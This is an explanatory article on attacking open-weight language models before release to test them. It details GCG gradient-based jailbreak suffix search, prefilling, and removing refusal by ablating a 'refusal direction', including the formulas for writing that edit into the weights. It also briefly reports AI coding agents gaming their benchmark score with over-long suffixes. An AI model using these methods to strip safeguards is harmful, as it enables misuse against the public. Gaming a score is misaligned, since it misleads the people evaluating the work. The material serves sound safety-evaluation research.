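# White-box attack testing of open-weight models before release

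## Why testers attack the weights before release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. In white-box attack testing, testers with full access to these parameters attack the model before its release to find out what other people could do with it afterwards. The testers may work for the developer or for an outside organisation.

Most outside testers of AI models work without the weights. They send requests through a programming interface (an API) and read what comes back. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators of the most capable models often get only API access, in some cases for less than a week. Such testing at least resembles how the public will use a model that is only ever available through an API, but people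 who can download a model's weights can do much more than send requests.

### What the file contains

A language model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple computing units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before and passes on a new number. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the weights as the strengths of the connections between units. Training adjusts these weights. For example, a unit with inputs of 2 and 1 and corresponding weights of 0.5 and −0.3 computes 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.3) = 0.7. Real networks then put the sum through a further simple function. A large model has billions of weights, which make up most of what a user downloads.

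Activations are the numbers the units produce while the model processes a particular text, like the 0.7 above. They change with every token (a word or piece of a word), while the weights stay the same from one request to the next. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token from the tokens so far. The software around the model then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

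A gradient measures how much a result changes when one of the numbers that produced it changes slightly. In the toy unit, raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.51 raises the result from 0.7 to 0.72, so the gradient with respect to that weight is 2. Raising the first input from 2 to 2.1 raises the result to 0.75, so the gradient with respect to that input is 0.5. In training, developers measure how wrong the model's output was and nudge every weight in the direction that reduces the error. An attacker can use the same calculation to find which change to the weights or the input would push the model towards a harmful answer. Calculating exact gradients requires the weights, so someone with only API access can at best estimate the gradients from a great many queries.

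Developers train models in stages. In the first, pretraining, they expose the network to billions or trillions of examples of text and other content. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base checkpoint continues whatever text it is given and already holds most of the model's knowledge, including some that the developer doesn't want it to have.

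The next stage is instruction tuning, in which developers train the base checkpoint further on examples of requests with good answers. They usually also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises the rest. The resulting instruction-tuned checkpoint answers a question where the base checkpoint might have added more questions. Further training of a checkpoint, on any data and for any purpose, is called fine-tuning.

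After pretraining, developers train the model to refuse requests they consider harmful. This training does not reliably remove what the model learned in pretraining. It changes how the model responds to certain requests by adjusting the same weights the model uses for everything else, and anyone who has the weights can keep adjusting them.

### A ladder of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gave the field its usual terms for levels of access. Black-box access covers only queries and outputs, grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers weights, activations, gradients and the freedom to fine-tune. The table divides access into finer levels and adds a column for the provider, because what the developer keeps matters as much to a release decision as what outsiders get.

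| Access | What a tester can do | What the provider can still monitor or withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Text API | Send requests and read answers; search by hand or by program for wordings that get past refusals; try attacks that worked on other models | Sees all traffic; can filter requests and answers, patch or withdraw the model, and close accounts |
| API with token probabilities, or with control over the start of the answer | Also measure how near the model came to complying, and let that guide the search; write the opening of an answer and see whether the model carries on | The same controls, and can switch off either feature |
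| Fine-tuning API | Also train the model on chosen examples and test the result; look for abilities that safety training had hidden | Can check the training data, keep filters around the altered model and revoke access; the weights stay on its servers |
| Full weights | Also compute gradients, read and edit activations, retrain with any objective, and run the model offline without limits | Can stop hosting the file and publish a new version; has no view of existing copies and no hold over them |

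Token probabilities let a tester see whether a rewording brings the model closer to complying. Suppose a model refuses a request ten times out of ten. From the text alone, a tester learns little about which rewording to try next. But if the first token of a compliant answer had a probability of 0.004, and some rewording raises it to 0.03, the tester knows to try similar rewordings, though the model would still refuse nearly every time. Charnock and colleagues add that probabilities give more accurate estimates of a model's abilities than repeated sampling does. They also warn that an outsider can use the probabilities to work out details of the model's size and architecture.

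Controlling the start of the model's answer is called prefilling, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) counts it among the well-known attacks. It works because refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the AI company Thinking Machines, which has released two open-weight models, lists this weakness among the things researchers learned only because they could study open weights directly.

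Researchers disagree about where fine-tuning belongs on the ladder. Casper, Ezell and colleagues class it as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues call fine-tuning on custom data grey-box and reserve "white-box" for access that also lets users set the training objective and see gradients. The categories overlap because a closed model with a fine-tuning API already gives strangers part of what a download would give them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment that used such an API to strip a closed model of its safety training, and notes that doing this with public weights is far cheaper and irreversible. Thinking Machines, which runs a fine-tuning service itself, accepts that such a service makes worse misuse possible than a plain API does, but considers it less risky than releasing weights because the provider can monitor use and cut it off.

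Testers can have white-box access without receiving a copy of the weights. Casper, Ezell and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any white-box procedure on the developer's servers but cannot copy the parameters. Developers of closed models have reason to insist on an arrangement like this, since a leak would expose their main asset. That reason is much weaker when the developer plans to publish the weights, but it still applies, because bad test results may lead the developer to cancel the release, and a leak would make the weights available despite that decision.

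### What publication changes

A company that sells access to a model normally builds a system around it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, the system built around it. Such a system may include filters that block harmful requests or answers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers can publish these filters alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can trivially switch them off. A determined attacker would start by doing so, so a pre-release test with the filters on is little guide to what that attacker could do.

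Developers also can't recall open weights once they have released them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model, outside evaluation found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI can't do the same for everyone using its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. Taking the file off a hosting site makes the model harder to find but doesn't affect the copies people already have.

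The developer also cannot monitor how an open-weight model is used after release. The provider of a closed model can see who uses it and for what, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* observes, and can restrict those users. Users of an open-weight model can run it on their own machines, where usage policies have no practical force. The model may also be passed along by many people, each of whom can alter it. If one of them planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, no test of the original file would find it.

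When someone discovers a new attack on a closed model, its developer can train against it or add a filter, but flaws in a downloaded copy of an open-weight model remain exploitable even if they are found after release. Pre-release tests therefore need to cover more than the attacks already known. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) apply a principle from safety engineering, that critical systems should be tested under stresses at least as extreme as those they will meet in use. Engineers, for example, design buildings for several times the expected load.

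Users can alter an open-weight model after release, so a test of the unaltered model through an API covers only one of the versions people may use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because its results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That argument holds for a product behind an API, but not for open weights.

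Whether developers should publish weights is still an open question, because the freedom to alter a model also makes it useful to independent researchers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point to the safety research that outsiders could do after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. But the stakes have grown. *TamperBench* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind closed ones, and leading closed-model developers warn that their own models may be crossing dangerous thresholds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing the misuse of open weights a shared international interest, since the risks cross borders and the safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

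### How easily the safeguards come off, and what is left

Developers used to estimate the harm of an open release mainly by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's account of its own testing, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that a key flaw of this method is that it studies only the released version. They distinguish two things an attacker might do with the weights: train the refusals away, or train the model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field.

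A white-box test measures how easily a model's safeguards can be removed and what the model can do without them. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose model A refuses 40 of 100 questions whose answers would help someone do serious harm, and model B refuses 98, so B looks much safer. Testers then remove the refusals from both models, and A answers 15 of the questions correctly while B answers 80. B might be fine as a closed product with good filters, but it is the more dangerous model to release for download unless its refusals are very hard to remove.

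The difficulty of removing a model's safeguards can be measured in money, data, computing time and skill. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can at best make removal sufficiently difficult. If removal takes little of these resources, refusal rates no longer matter to the release decision, which then depends almost entirely on the model's capabilities. Thinking Machines takes this position explicitly, saying that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in an open-weight release. The relevant measure is then the risk the model adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow, which the field calls marginal risk.

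Capability is harder to measure. Testers use prompting, tools or training to draw out the most a model can do, which they call elicitation. Some of this is possible through an API. Charnock and colleagues include in black-box access the option of querying a helpful-only model, a version whose refusals the developer has removed or never trained in. But the tester then depends on the developer's skill and good faith in making that version, and cannot check whether further training would bring out more capability.

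Che and colleagues stress that the worst behaviour found by trying inputs is only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce, because nobody can try every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power of 100 different strings of 20 tokens. Access to the weights makes the search much more efficient, but the result is still a lower bound, since an attacker with better data or more computing power than the testers had may still get further.

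### Three families of attack

Attacks on open weights fall into three types. In input search, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and looks for text that makes it comply, such as a suffix chosen with the help of gradients. In activation editing, the attacker changes the model's internal numbers while it runs, for example by removing a direction associated with refusal. In fine-tuning, the attacker changes the weights through further training, which a method called LoRA makes possible with little compute.

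*TamperBench* defines tampering as any modification of a model's weights or internal representations, which includes activation editing and fine-tuning but not input search. An API user can attempt input search, though less efficiently than someone with the weights, and can fine-tune if the provider offers it, but editing activations requires access to the weights or something close to it. Input search and activation editing can reveal only capabilities the model has already learned, whereas fine-tuning can teach it new ones.

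## Laboratory experiments: searching for jailbreak text with gradients

A jailbreak is text that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand, often as role-play. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an automatic search called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which is still the standard reference for this kind of attack. GCG leaves the model and the harmful request unchanged and adds a string of tokens, called the adversarial suffix, after the request. It then uses gradients to improve the suffix one token at a time, which requires access to the model's weights.

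*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) had already described short token sequences that caused errors across many inputs and several models. The sequences that worked on GPT-2, an early language model, were nonsense to a human reader, as GCG's suffixes usually are.

### How the search works

GCG needs a number that falls as the attack gets closer to working. Zou and colleagues chose an opening for the model's reply, a phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it. They defined the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model starts its reply with that phrase:

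loss = −log p(opening | request + suffix)

The probability of the opening is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second token given the first, and so on. If an opening has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.28, its probability is 0.14 and the loss (with natural logarithms) is about 2.0. A loss of 0 would mean the model was certain to begin that way.

The loss covers only the opening of the response because a harmful request has many possible answers, and a search for one exact answer would ignore the others. Zou and colleagues expected that a model that had begun by agreeing would usually go on to answer, which is the same weakness that prefilling exploits. They chose not to target only the first token, because a suffix could then succeed by changing the subject to something harmless.

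If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the suffix is 20 tokens long, there are about 2 million ways to change a single token, and running the model on each would take far too long. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how all these changes would affect the loss at once. The model can represent each input token as a list of 100,000 numbers, with a 1 for the token in use and a 0 for every other token. The gradient measures how the loss would change if any of those zeros rose slightly.

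GCG uses these estimates to shortlist promising swaps for each position. It draws a random sample from the shortlists and runs the model on each sampled swap to calculate the true loss. It keeps the swap with the lowest loss, computes a new gradient for the changed suffix and repeats, typically for hundreds of rounds.

In a toy example of one such step, the suffix has token A at some position, and the candidate replacements are tokens B and C.

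| Token | Loss predicted from the gradient | True loss | Probability of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | – | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| B | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.12 |
| C | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.25 |

The gradient favours B, but re-scoring shows that B would make the suffix slightly worse and that C would nearly double the probability of the opening. The search keeps C, and the next round starts from a loss of 1.4.

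The prediction for B was wrong because a gradient is only reliable for small changes. It describes what would happen if the input became 99% token A and 1% token B, but real text can't contain 1% of a token. An actual swap replaces A with B entirely, and the loss may not keep changing at the same rate along the way. The gradient is still good enough to narrow 2 million candidates to about 100 worth trying. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the exact gradient with a prediction that takes less compute, but still re-scores the candidates exactly.

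An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked in almost the same way, but it chose one position in advance and tried replacements only there, while GCG considers every position in each round. Zou and colleagues tested whether each method could make the open model Vicuna-7B output exact harmful strings. AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% of the strings and GCG on 88%.

The same search can produce a universal suffix, one that works on many requests. The attacker adds up the losses for several requests, or several models, and looks for swaps that lower the total. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones.

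### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues ran GCG on two open models of the time, Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. When they searched for a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful requests, they succeeded on 99% with Vicuna and 56% with Llama 2. They then optimised a single suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones, where it worked on 98% with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2. They used a generous standard, counting any reasonable attempt to carry out the request as a success.

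The results on closed models drew more attention, since nobody outside the companies could compute gradients for them. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on two families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then sent commercial models 388 harmful requests with these suffixes attached. The last column of the table counts a request as answered if any of several suffixes worked.

| Closed model (2023) | Request alone | Best single suffix | Any of several suffixes |
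|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, which may be why the suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues also found that a longer search could make a suffix transfer less well. In one run, the success rate on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, although the loss on the open models kept improving. The suffix was probably becoming too specific to the models used in the search.

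### How far suffixes transfer

Later work found transfer much less dependable. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested suffixes on 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. On Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, suffixes found using the model combinations from 2023 produced no increase in harmful answers. Suffixes also did not transfer reliably between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

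The developers of these three models had trained them for safety using people's or models' preferences between answers. Models trained this way were hard to break even when Meade and colleagues ran the search directly on them. Three suffixes optimised on Llama 2 13B raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points. Meade and colleagues found that models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to break with GCG, which succeeded more often and in fewer steps. A refusal test would have rated one of these, Saferpaca-7B, about as safe as the preference-trained Starling. On five ordinary safety benchmarks, Saferpaca-7B gave harmful answers to about 2% of requests and Starling to 1%.

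Their results also varied a lot between runs. They optimised three suffixes on both sizes of Llama 2 together, and two of the three got no harmful answers from either model. A tester who ran the search once and got one of those two would have concluded that the models were safe from this attack. Meade and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state how many runs they made.

Suffixes can also transfer better in one direction than the other. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes found on Llama 3.2 worked better on the less strictly trained Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. If this holds generally, suffixes found on well-defended models are the most worrying. In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trace much of the transfer between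 models to the first token of the target opening.

An attacker can also use many suffixes instead of relying on one. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) noticed that GCG keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and discards others from earlier rounds that also work. They used these discarded suffixes to train a model that writes new ones, and it could produce 200 for a request in 4 seconds. *SALSA* (2026) applies a similar idea to suffixes from several families of models, in the hope of learning what they have in common. Each search is slow, but one person can run it and many others can reuse the results.

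### Larger models and reasoning models

Most of the early experiments used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested GCG on two much smaller models and on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the replies were harmful. On a standard set of harmful requests, GCG succeeded 62.6% of the time on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama 3.2 1B and 4.0% on gpt-oss-20b. On requests for harmful code, it succeeded 12.3% of the time on gpt-oss-20b.

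Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack this way, perhaps because the loss changes in more complicated ways and the search gets stuck. The experiment can't establish this, because the three models come from different developers and only the largest one reasons before answering. To save computing power, Tan and colleagues also tried less than a tenth as many candidate swaps per suffix as the 2023 experiments did, so the 4.0% is best read as the result of a small search. As for code, they suggest that the model's reasoning is worse at spotting harmful intent in a programming task than in an ordinary question.

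A better search algorithm can make these attacks succeed more often. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI coding agents tried to improve the algorithm, starting with more than 30 published methods and testing their own versions under a fixed computing budget. Their target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI designed to classify messages as safe or unsafe. The test used 40 requests that the agents had not seen during development, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best published method got 47.5% of these requests past the classifier, while the best methods from two independent runs of the agents got 75% and 80% past.

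These are failures of a filter, so they don't show that a chat model would have answered the requests. But all the methods had the same target and computing budget, so the gap came from the algorithm alone. The agents had few new ideas and mostly combined and tuned existing methods, which means that earlier testers could have built much stronger attacks from what was already known. Late in one run, the agent began to game its score, for example by using longer suffixes than the rules allowed. This made its training results look much better but didn't help on the requests held back for testing.

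GCG's other successors change different parts of the procedure. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) lists methods that alter the target opening, the starting suffix or the place where the tokens go. Its own method runs several short searches and continues from a selection of their results. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) also studies placement. A developer that tests only with the 2023 version of GCG is using an attack that others have since improved in several ways.

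### Weaknesses as a test

The most obvious problem is the amount of computation required. Figures given by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) in *The Attacker Moves Second* imply that the original design needs about 256,000 queries to the model for one 20-token suffix. Meade and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours for each search, on models that are small by current standards. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) calls GCG "computationally extremely expensive" and tries to reduce the computation it needs. A developer with a large cluster can run many searches on one model, but repeating them for every release candidate, with enough runs to allow for luck, soon takes a lot of computing time.

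The suffixes also look nothing like ordinary writing. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) notes that a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model rates as too improbable, can easily catch them. If a company hosts the model behind such a filter, the success rate on the bare model may overstate the danger, but the filter gives no protection on a private copy. The strangeness of the text also helps testers, because the search finds strings that people writing jailbreaks by hand would be very unlikely to come up with.

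A more serious problem is that the target opening may not lead to a harmful answer. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran GCG on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and labelled 800 replies by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed to get a complete, faithful answer to the harmful request. In one example, a request about planting a bomb on a plane produced gardening advice. Llama 2 mostly refused outright. Gemma 2 almost never refused, but it would begin with the target opening and then stop short or write something useless.

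Lowering the loss further made refusals rarer but useless answers more common, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. Most replies failed even when Zhu and colleagues wrote the standard opening into the reply themselves, which makes the loss zero.

These results do not show that the models were safe. GCG's 16% success rate on Llama 3 was mostly due to the choice of opening. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the standard opening with openings chosen to suit each model, the rate rose to 70%, and it reached 80% when they let the search write the whole prompt instead of only a suffix. They suggest that developers may have trained newer models against the standard opening, and that this training did not carry over to others. They add that none of the answers contained materially harmful information beyond what is already on the internet, so even the 80% rate measures how often refusals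 failed and is little evidence of dangerous capability.

Finally, a defence can make the gradient useless without removing the inputs that jailbreak the model. For example, if the loss goes down like a staircase, the gradient is zero on each step and gives no direction, but a random search can still land on a lower step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this problem in defences for image classifiers in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which Nasr and colleagues cite when they argue for attacks adapted to each defence. A tester can check for it by also running searches that don't use gradients. If one succeeds where GCG failed, the defence probably made the gradient useless.

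### Comparison with adaptive and human attacks

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as an email, that diverts the model from the user's task. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues picked the attack most likely to work on each defence, gave it plenty of computing power, and got success rates above 90% against most of them.

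"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 defences but used GCG, a gradient-based search for jailbreak text, on only one of them, which adds a protective instruction to the prompt. GCG succeeded 96% of the time, and an attacking language model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time. The attacks on the other defences used reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and human attackers. The paper calls current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommends methods that work directly on text. Testers with only API access can also use these methods, because they need no gradients from the target model.

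More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On a selected subset, the human participants succeeded in 100% of cases, compared with 69% for the automated search. This comparison somewhat favours the participants because it combines their results but tests only one algorithm. The competition also covered prompt injections against AI agents, so its figures may not apply to harmful questions put to a chat model.

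*Claudini* gives some reason to rate gradient attacks more highly. Both studies tested Meta-SecAlign, which Meta researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search succeeded against it 96% of the time, compared with 2% for a fixed set of known attacks. In *Claudini*, the best existing gradient method, after careful tuning, succeeded 82% of the time on the 70-billion-parameter version, and the best agent-written methods succeeded every time. The gradient attacks had an easier task than Nasr and colleagues' search, since they only had to make the model output one particular word, but the results still show that a well-tuned gradient search can break a model trained specifically to resist attack.

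Both studies are evidence against relying on a fixed list of old jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that its set of attacks raised the rate of unsafe replies from 11.1% to 18.7% on average across the systems tested. For gpt-oss-120b the rise was only 3.3 percentage points, and three other recent open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies to the attacks than to the plain requests. These models did well against that set of attacks, but Meta-SecAlign's figure was even lower before anyone adapted an attack to it.

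### What suffix search adds before a release

Someone who has the weights and wants harmful answers would usually do better by fine-tuning the model, which removes the refusals for all requests at once and costs less. Suffix search is therefore a poor measure of what a determined person could do with a private copy, but it does measure how well the unmodified model resists attack. That matters because many people use open-weight models through services that run the published weights on their own machines.

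Customers of a service that hosts an open-weight model usually can't retrain the model or edit its activations. But anyone can download the same weights, use gradients to search for a jailbreak suffix, and paste the result into any service that hosts the model. The suffix doesn't have to transfer to a different model, although the service's own instructions and filters may still block it. Publishing a safety classifier carries a similar risk, because attackers can practise on it before they try to get past it in someone else's product.

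Suffixes found before release may also work on related models, such as fine-tuned versions or the developer's own closed products. Zou and colleagues found that suffixes for Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models, while Meade and colleagues found no reliable transfer between two sizes of Llama 2, so the developer has to test the suffixes on each model. Testing before outsiders have the weights gives the developer time to patch its closed models.

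It is unclear whether any developer runs such a search when deciding whether to release a model. Zhu and colleagues, working at Meta, attacked the company's own Llama models, but only after their release. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024), Microsoft's account of its Phi-3 models, describes repeated rounds of attack by an internal team followed by retraining. The developers of Apertus, an open multilingual model, tested more directly what an attacker with the weights could do. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), they made a version of every release candidate with its refusals removed, evaluated it and gave outside evaluators access to it.

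## Laboratory experiments: removing refusal by editing activations

Besides searching for a suffix to add to the prompt, someone with a model's weights can edit its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tried this on 13 open chat models from 2023 and 2024 in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found that removing a single direction from a model's activations was enough to stop most of its refusals.

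This attack is called refusal-direction ablation, though many of its users call it "abliteration". It needs no gradients, no further training and no examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues estimate the computing cost at less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters.

### Finding the direction and removing it

For each token, a model keeps a list of numbers, usually thousands, called the residual stream. Every layer calculates something from the list and adds the result back in. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, so moving in a particular direction in that space means changing the numbers together in fixed proportions.

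To find the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with an average of (2, 3) for harmful requests and (−1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1 that points from the harmless average towards the harmful one.

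A real model has many candidates because the averages differ by layer and token. Arditi and colleagues tested each candidate on requests they had set aside and picked the one whose removal reduced refusals most, provided that adding it caused refusals and removing it hardly changed the replies to harmless requests. They also excluded candidates that might work simply by blocking the words that usually begin a refusal.

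Ablation then removes whatever part of an activation x points along r:

x' = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x multiplies the matching entries and adds the results, which gives the distance x extends along r. For x = (2, 3), r·x is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. The part of x along r is 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.16, 2.88), and subtracting it from x leaves x' = (−0.16, 0.12). This has no component along r, because 0.6 × (−0.16) + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0. In a real model, the subtraction removes one dimension out of thousands and leaves the rest of what the model has computed about the request in place.

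### Writing the change into the weights

So far the edit happens while the model runs, but an attacker can also make it permanent. The residual stream is a sum, which starts with numbers for the token itself and grows as each layer adds its output. If nothing that goes into the sum has a component along r, the sum can't have one either. Arditi and colleagues therefore applied the same projection to every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

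W' = W − r(rᵀW)

This subtracts from each column of W its component along r, which gives the same result as ablation at run time. For example, suppose the stream holds (−0.16, 0.12) and the next layer would add (1, 2). With ablation at run time, the model adds the two to get (0.84, 2.12) and then removes the component of 2.2 along r, which leaves (−0.48, 0.36). With edited weights, the layer adds only (−0.32, 0.24), and the sum is again (−0.48, 0.36). Arditi and colleagues prove that the two methods match in general.

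The edited model is an ordinary file the same size as the original. Anyone who downloads it gets a model with its refusals removed and needs no special software.

### The 2024 results

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues gave them 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They searched each reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot", and had Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, label it safe or unsafe. On Llama 3 8B, ablation cut the share of replies with a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share labelled safe from 97% to 15%.

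The scores differ because a model can give a harmless answer without refusing. For example, when asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the edited Gemma 7B produced a recipe for something close to a bath bomb.

Arditi and colleagues also compared ablation with GCG, the gradient-based suffix search, on 159 requests from another public set, HarmBench. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each method succeeded, as judged by HarmBench's classifier. Every column except the last shows results with each model's default system prompt, a standing instruction that the software places before the user's request.

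| Model (2023) | Request alone | GCG suffix for each request | Ablation | Ablation, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 34.5 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 28.0 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 36.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.5 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 83.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | – | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Ablation had a success rate of 4.4% on the largest Llama 2 model with its default system prompt and 62.9% without it. Anyone running a private copy can delete the prompt, so a tester who left it in place would have badly underestimated the attack.

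The explicit safety instructions in the Llama 2 prompt do not seem to fully explain this result, because the same prompt had little effect when Arditi and colleagues gave it to the edited Qwen models. They also tried 12 different system prompts on the two 7-billion-parameter models. The success rate averaged 30.0% on Llama 2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 percentage points, and 76.7% on Qwen, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Llama 2 may respond more strongly to system prompts in general.

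Ablation did little damage to the models' other abilities. On most standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. The largest drop on these tests was 6.3 points, for Qwen 7B on school mathematics. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. All 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on it. Some of its questions are similar to ones a model might refuse. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited version suggested reasons for a cover-up.

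Removing the direction stops refusals, but the edit might do this by breaking something else that refusal depends on. To test whether the direction itself causes refusal, Arditi and colleagues added it while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse these too. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

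The researchers also asked the edited Llama 3 8B to repeat a standard refusal sentence, and it did so without trouble. So the edit had not merely blocked the wording.

The experiments also offer a partial explanation of how adversarial suffixes work. On Qwen 1.8B, a suffix found with GCG reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. With the GCG suffix, the parts of the model that contribute most to this activation shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. Arditi and colleagues studied only one suffix on one small model, so the explanation may not hold for other suffixes or models.

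### Activation steering

The reverse test is an example of activation steering, which means adding a scaled vector to the activations while the model runs:

x' = x + a·r

A positive value of *a* pushes the model towards refusing, and a negative value pushes it away from refusing. Steering with a negative value can remove refusals about as well as ablation does, but it affects ordinary requests differently. In the two-dimensional example, the average harmful request has a component of 3.6 along *r*, and the average harmless request has a component of −1.4.

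| Component along r | Average harmful request | Average harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.6 | −1.4 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Steering with a = −5 | −1.4 | −6.4 |

Steering moves the harmful request exactly to where harmless ones normally lie. But it subtracts the same amount from every input, so it also pushes the harmless request to −6.4, far from any value the model produced in training. Ablation moves the harmless request only from −1.4 to 0.

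Arditi and colleagues measured this side effect on Llama 3 8B. Ablation and steering both cut the share of replies with a refusal phrase to 1%. The researchers then calculated the model's average loss on replies that the unedited model had written to ordinary requests. The loss was 0.195 before any edit, 0.213 after ablation and 0.441 with steering, so steering made the model noticeably worse at predicting its own normal text.

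An advantage of steering is that a tester can adjust its strength, or switch it off, from one request to the next. Standard ablation has no adjustable strength because it always sets the component along r to zero. Steering normally lasts only while the software keeps adding the vector, although an attacker can also write a constant addition into the weights.

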